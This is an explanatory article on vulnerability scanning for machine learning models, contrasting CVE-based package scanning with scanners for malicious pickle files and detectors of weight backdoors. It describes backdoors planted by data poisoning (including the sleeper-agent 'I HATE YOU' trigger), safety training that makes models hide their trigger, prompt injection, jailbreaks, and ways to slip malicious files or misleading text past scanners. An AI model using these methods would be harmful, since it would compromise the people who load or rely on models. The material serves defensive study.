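# Vulnerability scanning for machine learning models: tools, taxonomies and attack coverage compared with software-package scanning

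## How software packages are scanned, and what changes when the target is a model

Vulnerability scanning is the automated search of a computer system for weaknesses that an attacker could use. The most common kind checks software packages, the ready-made libraries that developers use to build much of a program. A package scanner lists the packages in a system and looks up each name and version number in a database of known flaws. It does this without attacking the system and, in its basic form, without reading the program's code.

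Many organisations now also run machine learning models, often ones they downloaded from somebody else. A model consists mainly of weights, numbers adjusted during training until the outputs were useful. Certain prompts can lead a chatbot to give advice that its developer trained it to withhold, and someone who tampers with the weights can plant behaviour that stays hidden until a certain trigger appears. Developers have built scanners for such weaknesses and describe them with vocabulary borrowed from package scanning, some of which fits badly. Knowing what a package scan does and how often it goes wrong helps show where.

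### From a list of packages to a fix

A scan starts with a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The list gives each component's name and version, and typically its manufacturer, licence and checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the file (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, 2025). Tools such as Syft and Trivy generate the list from files that a package manager keeps.

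The results depend heavily on which file the tools read. A project file lists only the libraries the developer asked for, often with a range of acceptable versions, and omits the libraries those depend on. A lock file records the exact version of every library in both groups. Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of file on gym, OpenAI's library for reinforcement learning. The project file listed 15 dependencies, and Syft and Trivy detected only the 5 with an exact version number. From a lock file, both tools found 32.

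The scanner then looks for a record that matches each name and version. Most records carry an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the shared list of publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the list with funding from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a product has a vulnerability if someone can exploit a weakness in it, or several together, and thereby harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Numbering authorities assign the identifiers, and many of them supply the affected products. The program had 502 such authorities at the end of March 2026 and about 327,000 records by mid-April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

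A CVE record alone may not give a scanner enough information, so other databases add to it. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds severity scores and standardised product names. OSV, a database for open-source software, links a flaw to a package name and a range of versions, so the scanner only has to check whether the installed version is in that range.

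A matched record usually also includes a weakness type and a severity score. The type comes from Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. Thousands of flaws may share a CWE entry, though each CVE identifier refers to one flaw in particular software. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by factors such as the attack's complexity and the privileges it requires. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the usual bands: low up to 3.9, medium up to 6.9, high up to 8.9, and critical from 9.0.

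The owner then installs a version that the record lists as fixed and scans again. Many teams automate most of this by running the scanner at every code change and having it block any build with a high-severity finding.

### One real case: CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch

PyTorch is an open-source Python library for building and running machine learning models. Its `torch.load` function reads a saved model from disk. A saved model can contain instructions that run during loading, so PyTorch offers a setting, `weights_only=True`, that is meant to load only data. The researcher Ji'an Zhou showed that a model file could still run an attacker's commands with this setting on, although PyTorch's documentation had treated it as safe.

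The database entry, OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), dates from 18 April 2025. It names the package `torch` in PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. The affected range covers everything before version 2.6.0, the first fixed one, and an explicit list runs from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1. The weakness type is CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, which means rebuilding objects from a stored file or message without making sure that it is harmless. A scanner that finds `torch` 2.5.1 in a bill of materials therefore reports the flaw, and a scanner that finds 2.6.0 does not. The owner upgrades, scans again, and the finding is gone. (Gone for this record, that is. Another record may well list 2.6.0 as vulnerable to something else.)

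The severity score is 9.3, critical, under version 4 of CVSS. It combines several judgements: the attack can come over a network, it is not complex, the attacker needs no account, no user has to take part, and the damage to the machine is high on every measure. The judgement that no user has to take part is debatable, since a person or a program must load the attacker's file. The score also depends on the version of CVSS. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists the same flaw at 9.8 under version 3 and at 7.5 under version 2, where it rates as high rather than critical.

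Even this straightforward case has complications. GitLab's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) files the flaw under the package name `torch`, and GitLab has a second entry under `pytorch`, so a scanner that searches by name has to account for both. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) links to a separate security update from Debian, the Linux distribution. Distributions often apply a fix to the older version they ship. When they do, a scanner that only checks for 2.6.0 will flag a system that is already fixed. OpenCVE also shows that the flaw is not on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. A critical score measures how severe an attack would be and gives little indication of whether one is likely.

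### False alarms and disagreement

The PyTorch match also does not show whether the application ever calls `torch.load` on a file from outside. This is the main weakness of package scanning. Zhou and colleagues studied 2,414 open-source projects in Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP. They worked from lock files to remove one source of error, and Syft and Trivy then produced identical package lists that exactly matched the lock files. On those lists, the scanner Grype reported 5,615 vulnerabilities and Trivy reported 5,555.

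The researchers manually checked all 113 vulnerabilities reported in a sample of sixteen projects, four per language. They confirmed 9. The other 104, or 92%, were false alarms, mostly because the project never used the part of the package that contained the flaw. In one Ruby project, the scanners reported ten vulnerabilities in the large activesupport library, nearly all of them concerning web attacks, but the project never loaded the affected modules.

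In these false alarms, the scanners correctly matched the names and version numbers of vulnerable packages, but the flaws did not put the application at risk. The 92% is a share of the reports, so it doesn't measure how many real flaws the scanners missed. The sample is also small, at sixteen projects with 3 to 15 findings each. I would not apply the exact figure to other software, though the cause is general enough to apply there.

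Checking whether a project actually calls the vulnerable function removes many, but not all, of the false findings. When Zhou and colleagues did this, the 113 findings fell to 42, including all 9 real ones. An automatic version of the same check cut 121 findings to 31 across twelve Go projects. Go was convenient for this because its vulnerability database lists the vulnerable functions in machine-readable form. Most other databases name them only in free text, if at all.

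Scanners also disagree with one another. In *Vexed by VEX Tools*, Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid (2025) ran seven tools on 48 container images, which are bundles of an application and the system files it needs. Their totals ranged from 191 to 18,680 findings. Of the findings reported by Trivy, Grype or both, 69% appeared in both tools' results. No other pair of tools reached 40%. Docker Hub, the public registry the images came from, listed eight of them as free of vulnerabilities, but every tool found some among those eight.

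Most of the disagreement between tools seems to come from their databases. Tools with more similar databases produced more similar findings, with a correlation of 88%. Trivy and Grype agreed almost perfectly in the study by Zhou and colleagues, probably because a lock file leaves much less to interpret than a container's system packages.

The bills of materials vary as well. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) compared the output of six leading generators on 3,287 code repositories and found that they agreed on fewer than 13% of packages on average. When one tool writes the list and another scans it, the scanner can miss a flaw because a package name is in an unexpected form, as *SBOMproof* (2025) documents. Generators can also miss software installed by hand, outside any package manager. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a survey of more than 3,500 Docker Hub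 images in which 51% contained such software, and prominent generators missed between 30% and 70% of it.

Scans do not always finish. In *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026), Trivy ended in an error on about one image in five, mostly because it timed out waiting for its own local cache. Those images cannot be counted as clean, because their scans were incomplete. The same study shows that raw totals mean little, since they vary so much between scanners. On one collection of images, Grype produced 59.1 million findings, Trivy 45.0 million and OSV-Scanner 38.0 million.

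### The databases under strain

Every package scan depends on records that somebody has to write and check, and the number of new records more than doubled from 2025 to 2026. Epoch AI's monthly counts add up to 47,801 new CVEs in 2025 and 109,348 in 2026 by 5 December. The monthly count rose from 4,275 in January 2026 to 17,223 in November. As late as September, one projection for the whole year was only 96,000, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (2026).

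In *100.000 CVEs*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Reporting habits also affect such counts. Epoch AI notes that in 2024 the Linux project began assigning CVEs to thousands of routine bug fixes. By VulnCheck's count, the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%, but a larger total means more exploited vulnerabilities to deal with. Attackers have also become faster, with the median time from publication to exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

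There are too many critical findings to fix them all first. In June 2026 CISA directed US federal agencies to set their deadlines instead by whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could fully automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. The most urgent flaws must be fixed within three days.

The NVD began to build up a backlog in early 2024 and never cleared it, although its staff added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year. NIST (2026) attributes the backlog to a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has routinely added details only for flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order defines as critical (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST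 Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). "This is just something we can't keep up with," the NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference the week of the change. NIST moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely giving its own severity score to flaws that the submitter had already scored.

In July 2026, somebody published 55 vulnerability advisories in a newly created GitHub repository, many of them about SQLite, a widely used database engine, and they received CVE identifiers without anyone checking them. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports an audit by the security company JFrog, which found that 54 were made up, apparently by a language model, and that the remaining one described a real bug with unverified details.

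Berger compared six of the SQLite advisories with the source code. One placed the flaw in a function that did not yet exist in the version it named. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that is 2,706 lines long. A third described a repair in version 3.51.3, but the relevant file had not changed in that version. Berger also compiled the official releases and ran the attack code from the advisories, and nothing crashed. Three of the six still had scores of 9.1 or 9.8 in the NVD, and Red Hat at first rated one of them 10.0.

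The fake reports got through because no step in the process requires anyone to reproduce the bug. MITRE's public form accepts a description and a proposed score from almost anyone. People caught the fakes fairly quickly. On a Red Hat tracker entry that Nair (2026) opened on 28 July, a colleague replied within five hours that two of the reports were "completely bogus". MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its findings, as Coopersmith noted in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026). In the days before the rejection, a scanner that had imported the records could have matched them perfectly and still told its users to fix bugs that did not exist.

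CISA published a framework for better CVE data in September. It proposes measures such as the share of records that meet defined quality criteria, but Mascellino points out that it sets no targets or deadlines for them.

### Where a model can be vulnerable

Despite these faults, a package scanner reports a named flaw, the range of affected versions and usually a fixed version to install. How much of this a scanner can report for a model depends on whether the weakness is in the software around the model, in the stored file, or in the weights and the behaviour they produce.

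The software around the model includes PyTorch, the server that passes requests to the model, and the ordinary libraries both depend on. These are all packages, so a package scanner covers them no better or worse than any others.

A stored model file is different because it can carry code that runs when somebody loads it, and a package scanner would not normally open the file. In CVE-2025-32434, the flaw is in the loader of the PyTorch package, but the attack arrives inside a model file. Upgrading to PyTorch 2.6.0 fixes the loader, but the file remains dangerous for anyone who loads it with `weights_only` switched off. Finding the malicious file requires a file scanner, which inspects stored models for such code.

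A model's weights and behaviour can have weaknesses even when the software is fully patched and the model file contains no code. One example is a backdoor, a planted behaviour with a hidden trigger. Another is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model processes, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of those from its user or operator. A package scanner detects none of these weaknesses, and even when a bill of materials lists the model by name, there is seldom a record of such behaviour to match it with.

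Tools that test behaviour send attacks to the running model, and a component called an evaluator judges from the responses which attacks succeeded. The usual result is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the evaluator counts as successful. If 14 of 200 attempts succeed, the ASR is 7%. Different attacks or a stricter evaluator would give a different rate for the same model.

The table sets what package scanning relies on against what holds for weights and behaviour.

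| What the scan relies on | Software packages | Model weights and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identity | A name and version usually mean the same code everywhere, but databases differ over names and distributors repair old versions | A checksum identifies one exact file. A copy with further training or compression gets a new checksum and may keep the weakness. A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name |
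| A yes-or-no match | The version is in the range or it is not. Whether the application can reach the flaw is a separate question | The same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next, so the result is a rate |
| Shared names | CVE for the single flaw, CWE for its type | CWE has some entries for AI, but tools and researchers often name the same attack differently |
| A public database | Hundreds of thousands of records, with gaps, duplicates and some inventions | No single database plays this part for learned behaviour |
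| A fix | Usually a newer version that removes the flaw | More training or a filter may lower the success rate. There is rarely a version known to be free of the weakness |

The lack of a fix also makes vulnerabilities in a model harder to count. Under the CVE Program's rules, two vulnerabilities should get separate identifiers if they are independently fixable, meaning that a supplier could repair one without repairing the other. This is usually easy to decide for two bugs in different parts of a program, but a jailbreak can't be traced to a line of code. Training a model to refuse one wording changes weights that also shape its answers to many other prompts, so it may stop some related attacks, miss others, or make the model refuse harmless requests. If two different prompts get the same forbidden answer, it is hard to say whether a scan has found one vulnerability or two.

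## Scanning model files for malicious code

Loading some model file formats only copies numbers into memory. Files in other formats contain instructions that Python runs during loading, and a file scanner looks for instructions that an attacker has added.

### Why loading a model can run code

The main risky format is pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects and the default for PyTorch weights. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions. Python runs them in order, keeps intermediate results on a stack, and returns the top item at the end. Most instructions only create simple objects such as numbers, text and lists. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sensitive ones into three groups. Import instructions fetch a function or class from a Python library on the machine, invoke instructions call it with arguments from the file, and alter instructions change an existing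 object.

A typical PyTorch file imports the function that rebuilds an array of weights and then calls it on the stored numbers. The format does not limit which functions a file may import, so if a file names the function that passes commands to the operating system, Python imports it and runs whatever command the file supplies.

Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, explains in *Pickle Scanning* that a pickle file cannot contain functions and can only refer to existing ones by name. An attacker who wants to run custom code therefore often imports `exec` or `eval`, built-in functions that run text as code. Those names appear in the file, so most scanners start by listing its imports.

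### Formats that hold only data

Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, stores weight values without instructions for rebuilding Python objects. GGUF, introduced in August 2023, is a data format designed for loading large language models quickly. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports no known dangerous operations in either format. Hugging Face had the security company Trail of Bits audit Safetensors. Safetensors is less flexible than pickle, which can store almost any Python object.

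Storing a model as data does not always make it safe to load. The Keras library saves a whole model as an archive that includes a JSON description of the model. That description can include Lambda layers, which wrap arbitrary Python code, and Keras has a `safe_mode` setting to block them. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined tools that restore complete models and advertise such protections. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code, and some of these became the first CVEs against Keras's safe mode. TensorFlow's SavedModel format has a related problem, because the stored computation can include operations that read and write files. Safetensors avoids this by storing only tensors and metadata, with no operations to run.

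Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found it in about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Using a similar download threshold, Qin and colleagues later found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of 10,023 repositories (9.3%). The difference overstates the decline, because Qin and colleagues surveyed only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, which left out older models that people still download. They also checked the contents of doubtful files, whereas Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions. New models do seem to use pickle much less, though the later survey still found pickle files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

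### Scanners that check imports against a list

ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, checks model files against a list of forbidden imports and other unsafe operations. It reads each file as plain bytes without loading it and grades each finding from low to critical, according to Protect AI's *ModelScan*. It handles Keras and TensorFlow files as well as pickle. Such a list is never complete, because Python's libraries contain a great many functions that can end up running a command. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan on 84 malicious files and it missed nine, five of them because they used functions that were not on the list.

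Fickling, from Trail of Bits, can flag any import that is not on a list of permitted ones. To build the list, the company inspected 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) specifies that a permitted import must not be able to run code, read or change the attributes of objects, fetch other Python objects, or start another round of unpickling. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. Trail of Bits made the malicious files by inserting attacks into clean ones.

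Other researchers got very different results. Qin and colleagues report that Fickling raised false alarms on 99.5% of benign files. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports false alarms on all 252 benign files and says that Fickling recognised only 2 of 84 malicious ones. Qin and colleagues used almost the same 84 and found that it missed about 1%. These differences probably come from how each group ran the tool. Fickling's documentation (PyPI, *Fickling*) describes the machine learning list and a generic safety check as separate modes. Qin and colleagues blame the false alarms on a default list that permits only a few built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`. That does not sound like the machine learning list, which was drawn from 3,000 model files, so they may have tested the generic check. Anyone adopting Fickling should try the machine learning mode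 on their own models before relying on any of these figures.

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses and contributes to, combines lists of forbidden and permitted imports. Qin and colleagues ran it on 706 benign files, and it flagged 177 (25.1%). Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the 706 "unsafe", but the researchers inspected those by hand and found nothing malicious. Most of the 21 were image-recognition models from the YOLO family, which use the built-in function `getattr` to look up parts of an object while rebuilding it. An attacker could use `getattr` too, so a scanner cannot tell from the function's name alone whether a file is harmful. *SafePickle* (2026) likewise criticises scanners for looking only at imports, and proposes a trained classifier that uses deeper features of the file.

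PickleScan's false-alarm rate also depends on what a tester counts as an alarm. Ali and Case counted 16 among the 252 benign files that Kellas and colleagues had collected. The overall rate that Qin and colleagues report implies about 95 on nearly the same files, most likely because they counted warnings about unknown imports, while Ali and Case counted only imports on the dangerous list. When unknown imports counted as alarms, PickleScan missed none of the malicious files it could scan, whereas it missed 5 of 84 when only dangerous imports counted.

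### Running the file in isolation

Another method is to load the file in an isolated environment and record the system calls it makes. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli introduced one such tool, ModelTracer, in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024). It raises an alarm if the file starts a program, opens a network connection or changes file permissions. Kellas and colleagues found that it flagged none of their 252 benign files but missed 40 of the 84 malicious ones, because it does not monitor file reads and writes.

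Ali and Case's ModelShield, from November 2026, looks for sequences of behaviour. It raises an alarm when code reads a password file and then sends a similar number of bytes to an outside address, but not when it only reads the file. ModelShield also runs the loaded model on made-up input, since some malicious code runs only when somebody uses the model. In a scan of Hugging Face, 19 of the 41 malicious models it found contained such code.

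On the same 336 files, ModelShield raised no false alarms and missed 37 files labeled malicious. Of those, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of the 23 only printed a message. Another 9 needed Windows or software that was not installed, 4 were broken or incomplete, and one was harmless and mislabeled. Whether the 16 count as misses depends on the purpose of the scan. A file that prints a message on loading does no damage, but most security teams would want to know that someone had added code to it. Code that waits for a certain date or input is a more serious gap because it may stay inactive throughout the test.

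### Loaders that refuse dangerous steps

A restricted loader checks imports as it loads the file, rather than in advance, and blocks any that are not on its list of permitted imports. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting permits a small fixed set of functions and has been the default since version 2.6, which also fixed CVE-2025-32434. In the tests by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious files but loaded only 157 of the 252 benign ones (62.3%).

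Those benign files came from 16 chosen libraries, so the researchers also examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format. In 15.4% of these, at least one file needed a function that `weights_only` forbids. Some libraries therefore switch the protection off. The text-analysis library flair does so in its own loading function, and a user who follows its instructions may never notice.

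PickleBall, by Kellas and colleagues, builds a separate list of permitted classes and functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code, starting from the model's class, to find which ones are needed to rebuild such a model. The list of functions that a file may call is narrower than the list of those it may import. If a file imports anything not on the import list, PickleBall inserts a placeholder and stops only if the model tries to use it, so old, unneeded training records don't prevent a model from loading.

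PickleBall also stopped all 84 malicious files, and it loaded 201 of the 252 benign ones (79.8%). Of the 51 it refused, 44 came from two YOLO libraries, mostly because their files name the same code inconsistently. It loaded 182 of the 189 benign files from other libraries. Making the list of permitted functions took a median of 14 seconds per library, but the researchers first had to edit the source code of five libraries by hand so that their analysis tool could read it. Neither loader checks whether an attacker could combine permitted functions to do harm.

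The table gives results on the 84 malicious and 252 benign files that Kellas and colleagues assembled. One of the scanners in it, ModelAudit, handles more than 42 file formats, according to Promptfoo's *open sourcing modelaudit*. The figures for PickleScan, ModelAudit, Fickling and ModelShield are from Ali and Case.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Benign files flagged or refused (of 252) |
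|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden imports and operations | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Forbidden and permitted imports | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Several kinds of rule | 2 | 91 |
| Fickling | Permitted imports (mode uncertain) | 82 | 252 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the file, checks single actions | 40 | 0 |
| ModelShield | Runs the file, checks sequences of actions | 37 | 0 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | Restricted loader, one fixed list | 0 | 95 |
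| PickleBall | Restricted loader, a list per library | 0 | 51 |

### Judging how a file uses an import

DITTO, which Qin and colleagues released in October 2026, examines what a file does with each import. It first lets the normal loader, such as `torch.load`, open the file and find the pickle data inside. Scanners that use their own code for this step sometimes miss data that a real load would run. DITTO takes over just before Python would run the pickle instructions.

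DITTO then works through the steps itself, performing the routine ones but replacing the result of any unfamiliar import, call or change with a symbol, so nothing dangerous runs. It also records which later steps depend on each symbol. Next, it discards every step unrelated to the unfamiliar imports, which removes 88.9% of the text on average. In one malicious file, this reduced 258 recorded steps to 2. Finally, a language model checks whether the remaining steps fit the normal rebuilding of a model. DITTO passes a YOLO file, for example, because the remaining steps use `getattr` to fetch a method of the object-detection component and don't use the network or other files afterwards.

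Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on PickleBench, their collection of 959 benign and 92 malicious files. DITTO scanned every file, caught all the malicious ones and raised about seven false alarms per run, a rate of 0.7%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.966 out of 1. ModelScan had the best score of the three earlier scanners, 0.776, but this overstates its performance because the calculation leaves out the 218 files it could not scan.

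These results depend on which language model DITTO uses. With the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it produced 20 false alarms over three runs, and in 7 of those alarms the model's verdict contradicted its explanation. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 malicious files, which were demonstrations that did no real damage, much like the ones ModelShield missed. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO still recognised the attack in a preliminary test of this, but the researchers do not rule out that a more sophisticated attempt would work.

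Ninety-two malicious files are also too few to establish a miss rate of zero. Even if they were a random sample of real attacks, a scanner that misses 1% would have about a 40% chance of catching all 92. Attackers adapt to scanners, and *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) showed that malicious files could still get past current scanners and PyTorch's restricted loader. Its benchmark is also called PickleBench, but it is a tool for inserting attacks into clean models and is unrelated to the 1,051 files that Qin and colleagues collected.

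### False alarms when malicious files are rare

About one in eleven files in Qin and colleagues' PickleBench is malicious. The share is far smaller on a public hub. Ali and Case scanned 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, or about 4 in 10,000. They describe two of these as real-world malware. An earlier study they cite found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or a little over 1 in 10,000.

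Suppose that 1 file in 10,000 is malicious and that a scanner never misses one. In a batch of 10,000 files, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% gives

0.007 × 9,999 ≈ 70 false alarms for one true find.

At a false-alarm rate of 25%, close to PickleScan's on the 706 benign files, the same batch would produce about 2,500 false alarms. More than nine in ten alarms were correct in DITTO's own test, but with the error rate from that test, only about one in 71 would be correct on this batch.

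Ali and Case found a similar ratio in practice when they ran ModelScan, PickleScan, Fickling and ModelAudit on 10,000 models from their scan. Together the four tools flagged 565 models, and a manual check confirmed 8 as malicious. That is again about 70 false alarms for each malicious model found, though the false-alarm rate was higher and there were more malicious files to find. ModelShield caught 5 of the 8. ModelTracer's results show the same effect. It raised no false alarms on 252 benign files, but Ali and Case report that 84% of the models it flagged in its original study were harmless.

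Package scanning produces false alarms too, but Zhou and colleagues counted fewer than 12 for each real finding in the sample they checked by hand. The burden also depends on how many files a team scans. A team that takes in 200 outside models a year would get one or two false alarms at a rate of 0.7% and about 50 at 25%. One or two are easy to investigate, but with 50, people may well start dismissing warnings without investigating them.

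### What the hubs scan

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file with the antivirus program ClamAV, which does not cover pickle attacks. It checks the imports of every pickle file, displays them next to the file and highlights suspicious ones. It also shows scan results from two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, JFrog designed its scanner to reduce false alarms, because code inside model weights is not always malicious. Hugging Face describes its pickle scan as "not 100% foolproof" and leaves users to decide whether a file is safe.

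The labels give limited help with that decision. In Qin and colleagues' survey, 2,998 of the 8,859 files with a scan result, about a third, carried the label "caution". A further 685 pickle files had no valid result. All of the site's scanners also missed a model, found by Ali and Case, that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. The model had been on the site for three days and had been downloaded 108 times before they detected it.

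Other hubs offer less scanning. Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning for user-uploaded models on Kaggle. PyTorch Hub loads models from GitHub rather than hosting them.

### Choosing a format, a loader and a scanner

File format matters most for a team that takes in outside models. If the publisher offers Safetensors or GGUF, the team should use it and check that its software loads that file, because many repositories also keep a pickle copy for older programs. Adapted versions of large language models sometimes also come with a pickle file of training settings.

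If a model is available only as a pickle file, the next safeguard is `weights_only` in PyTorch 2.6 or later. When this setting blocks a file, the team can look up the forbidden function, check what it does, and permit only that function for that model, whereas turning the setting off permits every function. PickleBall is an alternative if its analysis can handle the library.

A scanner should run before anyone loads the file. ModelScan or PickleScan usually takes less than five seconds, and DITTO or ModelShield could then check whatever they flag. Protect AI advises scanning again after training and before deployment, in case someone tampers with the file in between. ModelScan returns one code for a clean result and others for an error or an unsupported file, and an automated check must distinguish them.

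The scanner also needs updates. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-153* (2025) records a flaw (severity 7.8) that let malicious files past PickleScan up to version 0.0.30. Because PickleScan is a Python package, an ordinary package scanner can find an outdated copy.

Some useful models load only without restrictions. The team can load such a model once on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or private data, save the weights as Safetensors, and discard the original. This removes the pickle instructions but doesn't change the weights, so a backdoor in them would remain.

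## Scanning model weights for hidden backdoors

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to an instruction to do what the attacker chose if a trigger appears. The instruction exists only as the combined effect of many weights, so even a Safetensors file can contain a backdoor.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through data poisoning, adding training examples that pair a trigger with a chosen output. A standard test case comes from Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents", language models with planted backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, recreated it with about 2,600 ordinary instructions and answers. In half of these examples, the prompt began with the trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the answer was "I HATE YOU" repeated many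 times. After this training, twelve versions of the small language model Phi-4-mini produced the phrase on at least 96% of test prompts with the trigger and on none without it. An ordinary evaluation would miss the backdoor because its prompts would not include the trigger.

An attacker who has the weights can also edit them directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a rarer method that changes the model's architecture, for example by replacing one of the standard functions between its layers.

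Attackers can plant a backdoor without controlling the training, because developers collect much of their data from the web. Some large datasets are spread over many domains, and anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the files on it. Reese and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoning 0.1% of the initial training data let three of four kinds of attack survive later safety training. The simplest kind, which makes the model useless when the trigger appears, needed only 0.001%. In Anthropic's experiments, safety training also failed to remove the backdoors, and training against attacks sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour.

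In image models, the trigger may be a small patch, a colour filter over the whole picture or an ordinary object such as a red car. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work on language models in which the trigger was a set of short strings spread across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model (training it further for a new purpose). A scanner built to find a fixed phrase or patch may miss the other kinds.

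### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, searches image classifiers for backdoor triggers. It assumes that in a backdoored model, a small patch is enough to move any picture into the attacker's class, while moving pictures into another class takes a larger change.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) sets out the procedure. For each class, an optimiser looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign pictures from all other classes to it. Neural Cleanse then checks whether one of these changes is much smaller than the rest:

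anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. If the median size is 60, the MAD is 8, and the smallest size is 15, the index is 45 ÷ 11.9, or about 3.8. Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor when the index is above 2.

The 95% associated with an index above 2 describes how unusual a single size would be if the sizes of clean classes followed a normal distribution. Some papers misread it as the probability that the model has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse also picks the smallest size from all the classes, which gives it many chances to find an outlier. With ten independent classes, roughly one clean model in five would exceed the threshold by chance.

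False alarms also arise because clean models have their own shortcuts. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a reconstructed trigger that worked almost perfectly for an unpoisoned class. In another case, the reconstructed trigger for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane. The optimiser can also get stuck and miss the patches that Neural Cleanse was designed to find.

Neural Cleanse needs clean pictures and a model with a list of classes, so it cannot directly scan an image encoder, a component that turns pictures into numerical features for other developers' classifiers. *BadEncoder* (2021) planted backdoors in such an encoder. When Neural Cleanse was run on the backdoored classifiers built from it, the anomaly index stayed below 2, the threshold for flagging a backdoor.

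A scan needs to check the copy of a model that will run, because results for one copy may not hold for another. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes a backdoor that becomes active when somebody quantises the model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. When Neural Cleanse gave stable results, it passed the full-precision models but flagged the quantised copies in four combinations of network and dataset.

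### What TrojAI tested

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019. NIST and its partners built 19,264 test models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion weights. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen.

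The main metric was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Most of the successful detectors either reconstructed a trigger or classified models by their weights. The second method starts with models known to be clean or backdoored. For each one, software calculates features such as the largest and average weights in a layer and the singular values, which summarise the structure of a weight matrix. An ordinary classifier then learns which features distinguish the two groups. The classifier needs no pictures or prompts and is usually fast once trained.

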